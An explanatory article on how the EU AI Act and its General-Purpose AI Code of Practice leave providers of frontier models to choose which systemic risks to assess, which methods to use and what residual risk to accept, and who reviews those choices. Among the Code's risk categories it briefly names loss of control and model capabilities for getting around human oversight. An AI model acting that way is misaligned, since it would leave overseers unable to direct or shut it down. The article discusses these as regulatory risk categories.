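# How much AI regulation leaves developers to decide about systemic risk, and who checks their decisions

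## The models, the duties and the bodies involved

Laws in the European Union and some American states require the companies that develop the most capable AI models to look for large-scale dangers in those models and reduce them. Legislators wrote these duties in general terms, so each company largely decides which dangers to examine, how to test for them, how much danger to accept and which safeguards are enough. Lawyers call this discretion, meaning a choice that a rule leaves to the company within limits that a regulator can review.

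The main European law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns the models those products are built on. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the definitions or core duties for these models. Article 55 contains the duties that matter most here. Its wording is the same in the original version, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, and in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, copied in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

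### General-purpose models and their providers

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system adds the interface, filters and other software that make the model usable. Article 3(63) of the Act, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into a variety of products. The definition applies whether a company offers the model as a download or through a paid connection, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

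It is hard to measure whether a model can perform "a wide range of tasks", so the Commission's 2025 guidelines use computation as a working test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, according to a Commission notice reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total used in training is a rough measure of how much effort went into the model.

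The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A company in California or China that supplies its model in the Union has the same duties as one in Paris. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their model carries systemic risk.

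### What makes a risk systemic

The Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that meets several further conditions.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 can later fall short of it as competitors improve, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The word "specific" also narrows the definition. Much weaker models can write a passable phishing email, so phishing in general seems a poor candidate for a systemic risk, whereas finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software seems a better one. Drawing the line between such cases requires judgement.

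The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. The definition refers to the market because the Act's stated purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The impact can result from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because foreseeable effects are enough, a risk can qualify before any harm occurs.

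Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the provider through the businesses that build on its model to the people who use their products. A weakness in one model can appear in thousands of products at once, which is a large part of the reason for regulating models separately from systems.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) sets no numerical threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, at which an impact becomes significant. It also lists no particular hazards, such as biological weapons. Two competent people could therefore apply it to the same model and identify different risks.

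### How a model enters the regime

Classification appears more mechanical. Under Article 51, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That threshold is a hundred times the one in the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they will often learn this before training ends. The duty to notify is tied to high-impact capabilities and not only to the computation figure. A provider whose model reaches the frontier with less computation should therefore notify the Commission too, though it has to recognise on its own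 that the model qualifies.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. The burden is on the provider, so the Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

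The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. This can be a model that a provider failed to notify, or one that the Commission judges equivalent in capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission has indicated that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that run AI agents. A provider can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and only with new reasons.

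Computation is a convenient trigger because a company can calculate it before testing the model, but it can catch ordinary models and miss dangerous ones. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons published a comment that many models were probably already above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation. Raising the threshold would exclude some ordinary models, but it would also mean that more of the capable models trained with less computation were covered only if the provider notified the Commission or the Commission designated them.

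### How many providers this affects

In a July 2025 statement, the independent experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for these duties said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them. The statement opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of their text. They based the assumption on the first condition in the definition, reasoning that few companies can pose systemic risk if it is specific to capabilities at the frontier. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it, set up a fast way to contest the presumption, or state openly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

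No official count exists to compare with that assumption. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, but no such list appears to be public as of early October 2026. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies concerned. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. A month later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gave a second-hand count of more than 30 models already above it, a figure that deserves little weight.

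These are counts of models, and a large developer can have several on the market at once. Thirty models could easily come from a dozen companies, so the number of providers may still be close to what the drafters had in mind, even if the number of models is not. The number of providers matters for everything that depends on discretion, because a regulator can debate individual judgements with ten companies in some detail, but with a hundred it would have to sample or only check that the paperwork exists.

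The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. According to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the threshold is still 10^25.

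### The four duties

Once a model is in the class, Article 55(1) adds four duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose model has. In plain words, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they arise from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
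- keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them and possible remedies to the regulator without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The second duty is the broadest, and the other three largely support it. It covers risks from development, which fits a little awkwardly with the definition of a provider, because a company only becomes one by placing a model on the market.

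### The AI Office, the scientific panel and the Code

The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal existence, so the Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. The Commission has exclusive competence over these models, so national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, have only a marginal role. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

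The office may not have enough staff to do so. The drafters wrote in 2025 that its AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also found that nobody in the office was assigned to monitor the frontier of AI development. Just before enforcement began, the EU announced 38 additional staff for the office, according to *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express, citing the Associated Press).

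A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The office has separately appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser.

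The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the four duties into procedures. It is voluntary, and a provider that signs it, called a Signatory, may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern general-purpose models in general. The third, Safety and Security, is for models with systemic risk, and "the Code" from here on means that chapter unless stated otherwise. The European Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Over nine months, providers, civil society and other experts commented on the drafts in several rounds, but the providers did not write the rules themselves. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

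### Dates

The duties in Chapter V have applied since August 2025, according to the articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules on supervision and fines began to apply a year later. Some press reports wrongly say the duties started in August 2026.

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- July 2025: the Commission publishes the final Code.
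- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 27 July 2026: the Omnibus enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers begin.
- Late August 2026: the AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
- 2 August 2027: the deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

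The last date applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they were already on the EU market in July 2025, when the drafters named them as examples of the most advanced models there. During the year without enforcement powers, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them.

The Omnibus changed fairly little for these providers. Its postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems and do not affect the model duties. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. A new paragraph entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, subject to the budget. The office also gained exclusive supervision of many systems that a provider, or another company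 in its group, builds on the provider's own model, so it will often supervise both a model and the chatbot built on it.

The central obligation in Article 55 is that a provider must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The article does not specify how thorough the assessment has to be, which method the provider should use or how much risk may remain afterwards. The provider initially decides what is good enough, and it can claim to have assessed the risks whether it spent an afternoon or six months on the work.

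## Where the law leaves the choice to the provider

Whether an afternoon's work could satisfy Article 55 depends on what the provider is free to decide. The provider must choose which risks to examine, which methods to use, and how much risk to accept. The law leaves all three choices partly open, some more than others, and a good reason for trusting a company with one may not justify trusting it with another.

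### Three decisions

A provider must first decide which of its model's possible harms are systemic risks. Article 55 covers "possible systemic risks at Union level", so the provider must apply the general definition in Article 3(65) to its own model. The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, narrows this choice by requiring every Signatory to assess four specified risks, including cyber offence. Each Signatory then lists other possible risks, analyses them and decides for itself which are systemic. For example, a Signatory whose model is unusually good at finding flaws in software must assess the risk of cyberattacks, but it could conclude that the model's effects on users' mental health are not a systemic risk.

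The provider then has to choose its methods for evaluating the model. Article 55 requires only "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Under the Code, the methods must be appropriate for the model and the risk. Examples range from sets of questions and answers to trials that measure how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task. The provider can express its risk estimate as a range of percentages or as a single word such as "moderate". Its safeguards must also be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against attempts to get around them. The Code is more specific about security and lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, though a Signatory may replace them with others that achieve the same objective.

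Finally, the provider has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, but does not say how much mitigation is enough or what counts as adequate. Under the Code, a Signatory may proceed with a model only if it meets the acceptance criteria, but the Signatory writes and justifies those criteria itself.

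Being strict about one decision doesn't make up for being lax about another. A provider could test for cyber offence with the best methods available, then set the acceptable level so high that no result would delay the release. It could also set a sensible level but use a test too weak to show that the model has reached it. Anyone checking a provider's work has to look at all three decisions together.

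Some of the openness in these texts comes from ambiguity rather than discretion. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (April 2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on these models. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. A court can resolve an ambiguity, such as what "systemic risk" means, with a ruling that providers must follow. Providers would still have discretion even if every word's meaning were settled, because several different tests or safeguards can be appropriate for the same model. Until the courts rule, providers in effect make the first decision about both what the law means and which measures are appropriate.

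### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" require

Much of a Signatory's freedom depends on three terms, which the Code defines in its glossary:

- Best practice means the processes and methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time.
- State of the art means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
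- Appropriate means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative still.

Best practice depends on what the providers themselves accept. If there are only 5 to 15 providers, as the drafters assumed, they could keep the standard low by all settling for the same mediocre test. The state of the art is harder to keep low this way because it includes research. A technique from a university laboratory can qualify before any company has adopted it. But there is no official list of state-of-the-art techniques, and specialists can disagree about which ones qualify, so the provider has to make the first judgement here too.

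"Appropriate" is the most flexible of the three. A method has to be suitable, meaning able to do the job, and necessary, which gives the provider a reason to leave out work that adds nothing. The Code's first recital limits the freedom that the definition alone would seem to give providers to choose best practice over the state of the art. It states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A provider could probably skip an expensive trial with human participants if a cheap test showed that its model couldn't answer even basic questions about the subject, but not if the test gave a mixed result.

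The Code requires model evaluations, elicitation (bringing out a model's full capability during testing), risk modelling and risk estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art". The scenarios a provider imagines, the risk tiers it defines, its safety margin and its safeguards need only be appropriate. So the Code is stricter about how a provider measures a risk than about how much risk it accepts or what it does in response, although the Framework as a whole must also be state-of-the-art. The glossary doesn't define "adequate" or "acceptable".

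Recital 6 adds that if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety or security through more efficient alternative means, those means should count as advancing the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. This is sensible where the outcome is measurable. For example, a provider that replaces one content filter with a cheaper one can attack both and count how often each fails. It is much harder to show that two ways of preventing a catastrophe are equally good when the catastrophe has never happened. The word "demonstrate" puts the burden of proof on the provider, but the recital doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

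Other recitals affect how much freedom these terms give. Assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risk, and a provider can cite this to justify doing less. The precautionary principle has an important role where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, so the AI Office can cite it to ask for more. All commitments must be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so a provider has a weak defence if it follows the letter of a measure but defeats this aim. Signatories must also be able to explain to the AI Office why they chose a particular method.

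### Why legislators regulate this way

A legislator who wants companies to control a danger has roughly three instruments. One is a fixed rule, which specifies the conduct. The Code contains some fixed rules, such as the two-day deadline for reporting that a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An inspector can check whether a company met that deadline by comparing dates. Another instrument is an open standard, such as an "adequate level of cybersecurity", which states a goal and leaves the regulator or a court to decide afterwards whether the company reached it.

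The third instrument is a duty to run a management process. The company has to study its own operations, find the dangers, write a plan, follow it and keep records. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this management-based regulation in a 2003 paper. Food safety is a standard example. Each plant works out where contamination could enter its production line and sets controls at those points, because a single set of controls wouldn't suit both a dairy and a cannery. Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach suits industries whose companies differ a lot and whose results a regulator can't easily measure. A regulator could prescribe the same technology to companies that were alike, or set a limit on results it could measure.

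Chapter V of the AI Act and the Code use all three instruments. The 10^25 threshold is a fixed rule, Article 55 consists largely of open standards, and the Code is mainly a management process with some deadlines and numbers. The most advanced AI models clearly meet the condition about measurement, since nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will contribute to a biological attack. They meet the condition about differences less clearly, because a few companies build broadly comparable models and the Code requires all of them to assess the same four risks. These similarities are an argument for more uniform testing rules than the Code contains.

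Fixed rules also become outdated. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives an example from European fisheries law, taken from the legal sociologists King and Thornhill. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that smaller fish could escape and sustain the stock. Scientists later questioned this approach, because catching the largest fish removes the ones most likely to breed large offspring. Carey argues that law can turn an uncertain scientific belief into a binding norm, which stays in force after the science changes. He doesn't conclude that vague rules are better, since companies can't anticipate what they will require.

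### The arguments about latitude

The most common argument for leaving choices to providers is that they know more. A provider has the training data, the internal test results and the unreleased versions of its model, while the AI Office mostly sees what the provider gives it. Carey accepts that this makes delegation look reasonable, but argues that delegation lets the experts limit what counts as a systemic risk. He expects them to favour risks they can quantify and model by technical means over others, such as harm to fundamental rights.

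His reply concerns the choice of risks and has some force there. The argument from developers' knowledge is strongest for the choice of methods, because people who have worked with a model for months are likely to know how to get it to show its abilities. It is weakest for the level of acceptable risk, because someone can know how a model works without knowing how much danger the public should have to bear. Most of the people who would bear that danger also have no say in the company's decision.

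Supporters of latitude also point out that methods change fast. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy next year, and a law that prescribed it would make providers waste effort on it. The authorities can update a code, but when the Code's chairs published the final version, they recommended a review on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field, so fast change is still a reason to let providers choose particular tests and safeguards. It does little to justify letting them choose things that change slowly, such as the format for risk estimates.

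Critics of this discretion argue that providers earn money by releasing models and lose it by waiting. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that extensive provider discretion, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Carey similarly objects that the companies whose models create the risks helped define their own duties.

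The profit motive isn't a decisive objection to giving a provider discretion, but it does mean that somebody outside the company needs to check its decisions. Defenders of discretion can argue, with some force, that a disaster would also be terrible for the company responsible. But most of the damage from a large accident would fall on people outside the company, and a cautious provider may lose customers to a less cautious one well before any accident happens. The Code offers a partial safeguard by letting a Signatory satisfy its duty to allocate responsibilities by, among other things, giving the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products, though that executive still works for the company.

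This freedom also makes providers hard to compare. If one company rates a risk "moderate" and another gives a range of percentages for a differently defined harm, the AI Office can't tell which model is more dangerous, and neither company can easily show that its rival is doing less than it should. Providers could report a shared set of basic results alongside their own methods, though relying on a single number would invite companies to improve their score without reducing the danger. The AI Office receives documents from all Signatories, so it is well placed to work out what the shared set should contain.

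### How the drafters arrived at this text

The AI Office opened the drafting process in the summer of 2024 and received 427 submissions to its first consultation. The chairs published a 36-page first draft in November, organised into measures and sub-measures. The 66-page second draft, published in December, was the version closest to a checklist, as it introduced key performance indicators (KPIs), which were concrete signs that a provider had carried out a measure.

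The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) then dropped the KPIs and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", and the chairs told participants not to expect KPIs in the final version either. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described the change as a move from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations that give providers more room in how they meet the Code's safety aims. The third draft also narrowed the requirements for third-party evaluations and asked providers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

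An outsider can check an indicator without agreeing with the provider's reasoning, but somebody has to read and judge a report. Removing the KPIs therefore shifted work from the drafters to the AI Office. The drafting principles in the European Commission's document suggest that the KPIs were removed because the chairs wanted to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics", which could let companies comply on paper without achieving a measure's purpose. But the chairs also wrote that providers should clearly understand how to meet each measure, which is harder without indicators.

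The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the statutory deadline. It has ten commitments on safety and security, down from sixteen in the third draft, and no KPIs. It still gives a few numbers, often as examples, such as 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. The chairs also reworded the passage on alternative means, changing "we should support their wider adoption" in the third draft to a final recital under which such means only merit consideration for wider adoption.

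Participants disagreed about whether these changes went too far or not far enough. Some providers still found the Code too demanding, although they had their own workshops with the chairs. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Civil-society groups objected that the drafters had conceded too much, particularly on fundamental rights. Carey notes that the drafts had moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that every provider had to assess to a list for "potential consideration". The final text partly meets this objection. Risks to fundamental rights are one of five broad types that a Signatory must consider when it looks for systemic risks, but they are not among the four that it must assess in every case.

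### What signing the Code is worth

Lawyers disagree about the Code's legal effect. In an article on the first draft, LexisNexis wrote that following a code gives a "presumption of conformity" until formal standards exist. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that adherence carries no legal presumption. A presumption would require the AI Office to treat a provider that follows the Code as compliant unless it could show otherwise, whereas without one the office can weigh adherence against other evidence.

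The text of the Act supports the second view. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on codes of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The next sentence of Article 55(2) grants the presumption of conformity only for those standards. Article 40, the general provision on harmonised standards, does the same. Article 56, which covers how codes are drawn up and how the Commission assesses them, contains no presumption. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, codes are meant to "contribute to the proper application" of the Act. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces also treats reliance on a code, compliance with a standard and alternative means as separate ways to demonstrate compliance.

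In the preamble to the Code's third draft, Signatories recognised that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act", and the final Code repeats the statement among its objectives. A provider could therefore follow every measure and still breach Article 55, for example if its assessment missed a danger it should have found. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission, in its opinion of 1 August 2025, confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. This doesn't change the provider's position, because the Commission was judging the document and not any provider's conduct.

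The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Even if adherence to the Code did create a presumption, a provider would first have to show that it had adhered, which would require showing that its methods and safeguards were appropriate. The AI Office could contest that directly. The Code is also often imprecise, which would make a presumption less useful.

Signing the Code still has advantages. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised organisations that follow the Code a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than those that comply in another way. The Commission has also said that its enforcement will focus on whether Signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. However, signing does not prevent the AI Office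 from disagreeing with a company's judgement.

### Providers that do not sign

The original Act let the Commission extend a code beyond its signatories. Under Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying a law, and give it "general validity within the Union". The legislators never explained the phrase. On one reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. The Omnibus removed this power, according to the legislative summary by BILL.

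As a fallback, the Commission could also issue its own "common rules" if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate (provision quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Commission approved of the Code one day before that date, so it did not need to issue them. During the drafting, the possibility of stricter rules from the Commission gave providers a reason to cooperate. That pressure has largely gone now that the Code is finished and the Commission has no power to make it apply generally.

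Article 55(2) of the Act still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the deletion removed the formal procedure for approving one. The sensible reading is that "approved" now covers a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, since otherwise even the Signatories would count as not adhering to an approved code.

A provider outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act doesn't define these means, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains how they satisfy the Act. The Commission has also warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because it will know less about how they work. A company can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter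 but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it counts as a Signatory for the duties in Article 55 but must demonstrate compliance with its transparency and copyright duties by other means.

Because Meta rejected the Code, it formally has more freedom than Signatories. It has not committed to assess the four specified risks, define risk tiers or hire independent external evaluators, and it could use quite different methods to make its case. But Article 55 still applies to it in full, and a gap analysis compares its approach with the Code. If Meta omits something that Signatories do, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate, without an agreed text to rely on.

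## Deciding which risks count as systemic

A Signatory starts its full assessment of a model with Commitment 2 of the Code, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's edition, which requires it to identify the systemic risks that could come from the model and write scenarios for each. It then analyses only those risks, so a risk it leaves out gets no risk tier and no safeguards of its own unless something later makes the Signatory look again.

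Measure 2.1 puts the four specified systemic risks on the list automatically and leaves the provider to find any others.

### The four fixed risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code defines the four risks as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier to acquire.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
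- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by aiming persuasion, deception or personalised messages at large populations or important decision-makers.

A Signatory can't remove one of these risks on the grounds that its model is too weak to be dangerous. It can still conclude, after analysis, that the risk is low.

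The definitions also leave some room for interpretation. A model contributes to cyber offence if, among other things, it "significantly" lowers the barriers for attackers, but the Code gives no measure of significance. Manipulation has to be strategic, so the definition covers a campaign that uses a chatbot to write tailored lies for millions of voters, but probably not a chatbot that gives voters the wrong election date through an ordinary error. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers keep considerable discretion even over biological risk, because they decide how to evaluate it, document it and explain it to the AI Office.

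### How a provider finds other systemic risks

The provider first lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that Signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, non-human welfare, democratic processes and concentration of power.

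While compiling the list, the provider must consider general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and any serious incidents or near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office can therefore raise a risk that every Signatory must consider, without amending the Code. One place to do so is the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Signatories set up the Taskforce to apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. But after considering the information, a Signatory can still decide that the risk isn't systemic.

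The provider then analyses where each candidate risk could come from and what kind of risk it is. For the sources, Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, such as finding ways around human oversight, and 10 propensities (tendencies in a model's behaviour), such as discriminatory bias. It also lists 13 other factors, such as the number of users and the model's access to tools. The provider can add more.

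For the nature of the risk, Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics, which come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. A candidate that lacks any of them drops out:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. This excludes harms that much weaker models cause just as well, such as ordinary spam.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market. This excludes harms that affect few people or have little effect in the Union.
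- Its impact can spread at scale across the value chain. This excludes harms confined to one product or customer, such as a fault in a single company's internal chatbot.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, criticises this vocabulary in a paper whose abstract appears in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. He argues that terms as similar as "high-impact" and "significant impact" can lead readers to confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects, and he asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. A provider could shorten its list of systemic risks by reading all three conditions strictly.

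Six contributing characteristics also inform the decision. None is required for a risk to be systemic, but a provider will find it easier to reject a risk that has few of them. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Code.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | A harm that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may appear at the frontier | Factual errors that become rarer as models improve |
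| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as more people use the model | Sabotage by one group that has stolen the model |
| High velocity | The harm can happen faster than anyone can respond | A gradual decline in people's writing skills |
| Compounding or cascading | The harm can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | A leak that harms only the people whose data it exposed |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Repair would take extraordinary effort or is impossible | A fault that the provider fixes with an update the same day |
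| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Bias spread over millions of small decisions |

The Code has no formula for combining these characteristics. Where Appendix 1 is unclear, Signatories should interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm as well as the Act's definition.

### Two candidates: discrimination and concentration of power

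Suppose hundreds of employers, banks and landlords use products built on the same model, which ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a similar case, in which bias in a leading language model spreads through hiring, lending and content moderation.

The provider would struggle to justify leaving this risk off its initial list, because Appendix 1.1 includes non-discrimination among its examples. In its analysis, the provider would also find that the model's bias is an obvious source of the risk and that the risk could easily spread across the value chain. If enough employers and banks relied on the model, the impact could be significant. The provider's best reason for dropping the risk would be that bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since small models and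 simple scoring programs discriminate too.

That reason is reasonable, but it can be challenged. Companies may trust only the most capable models with such decisions, in which case a model's bias has so much reach because of its capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats bias as a systemic risk that becomes relevant when many people use a model. But wide use alone doesn't make a risk specific to advanced capabilities, so two careful providers could still reach opposite conclusions.

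The Code doesn't define concentration of power, but one version of the danger is that a small group uses AI to replace the officials, soldiers or engineers whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Weak models could not do this work, so the risk seems specific to high-impact capabilities. Such a concentration of power could also be hard to reverse, and a few people could cause enormous harm.

A provider could instead argue that this harm doesn't spread across the value chain. If the provider itself or a single government customer used the model to gain power, no other business would need to build a product on it. The provider would have a weaker case for dismissing the risk as speculative. Under the Code's recital on the precautionary principle, Signatories should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and development when they identify risks, so they shouldn't reject one just because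 nobody has seen it happen. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it may be the organisation whose power is growing.

Both risks would probably reach the final judgement, where the Signatory could reject them. In its Model Report, the Signatory must describe how it looked for risks of the five types and justify the systemic risks it found. The Code does not expressly require it to justify each risk it rejected. Signatories must keep track of "key decisions" in their assessment so that they can give the AI Office evidence on request, and a decision to exclude discrimination looks like a key decision. But a Signatory could claim that a one-line note was enough. A short explanation for each rejected example would take little effort to write and would let the AI Office see which essential characteristic the Signatory thought was missing.

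### The dispute over fundamental rights

Critics object that the fixed list covers catastrophes but leaves most harms to fundamental rights to the provider's judgement. Hacker and colleagues trace the problem to the AI Act itself. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since many other models can cause the same disruption.

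They support this with a comparison to finance, where regulators have studied systemic risk for decades. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. Research on such crises focuses on how institutions affect each other. A definition based on the capabilities of a single model can miss such interactions. For example, several lenders might use different models trained on similar data and all reject the same people, even though no single model looks especially dangerous.

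Hacker and colleagues propose judging systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual injuries, whether the harm could be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it cascade. A risk can meet these criteria without coming from a frontier model. Hacker and colleagues also prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to deal with four categories of systemic risk, including negative effects on fundamental rights and risks to elections.

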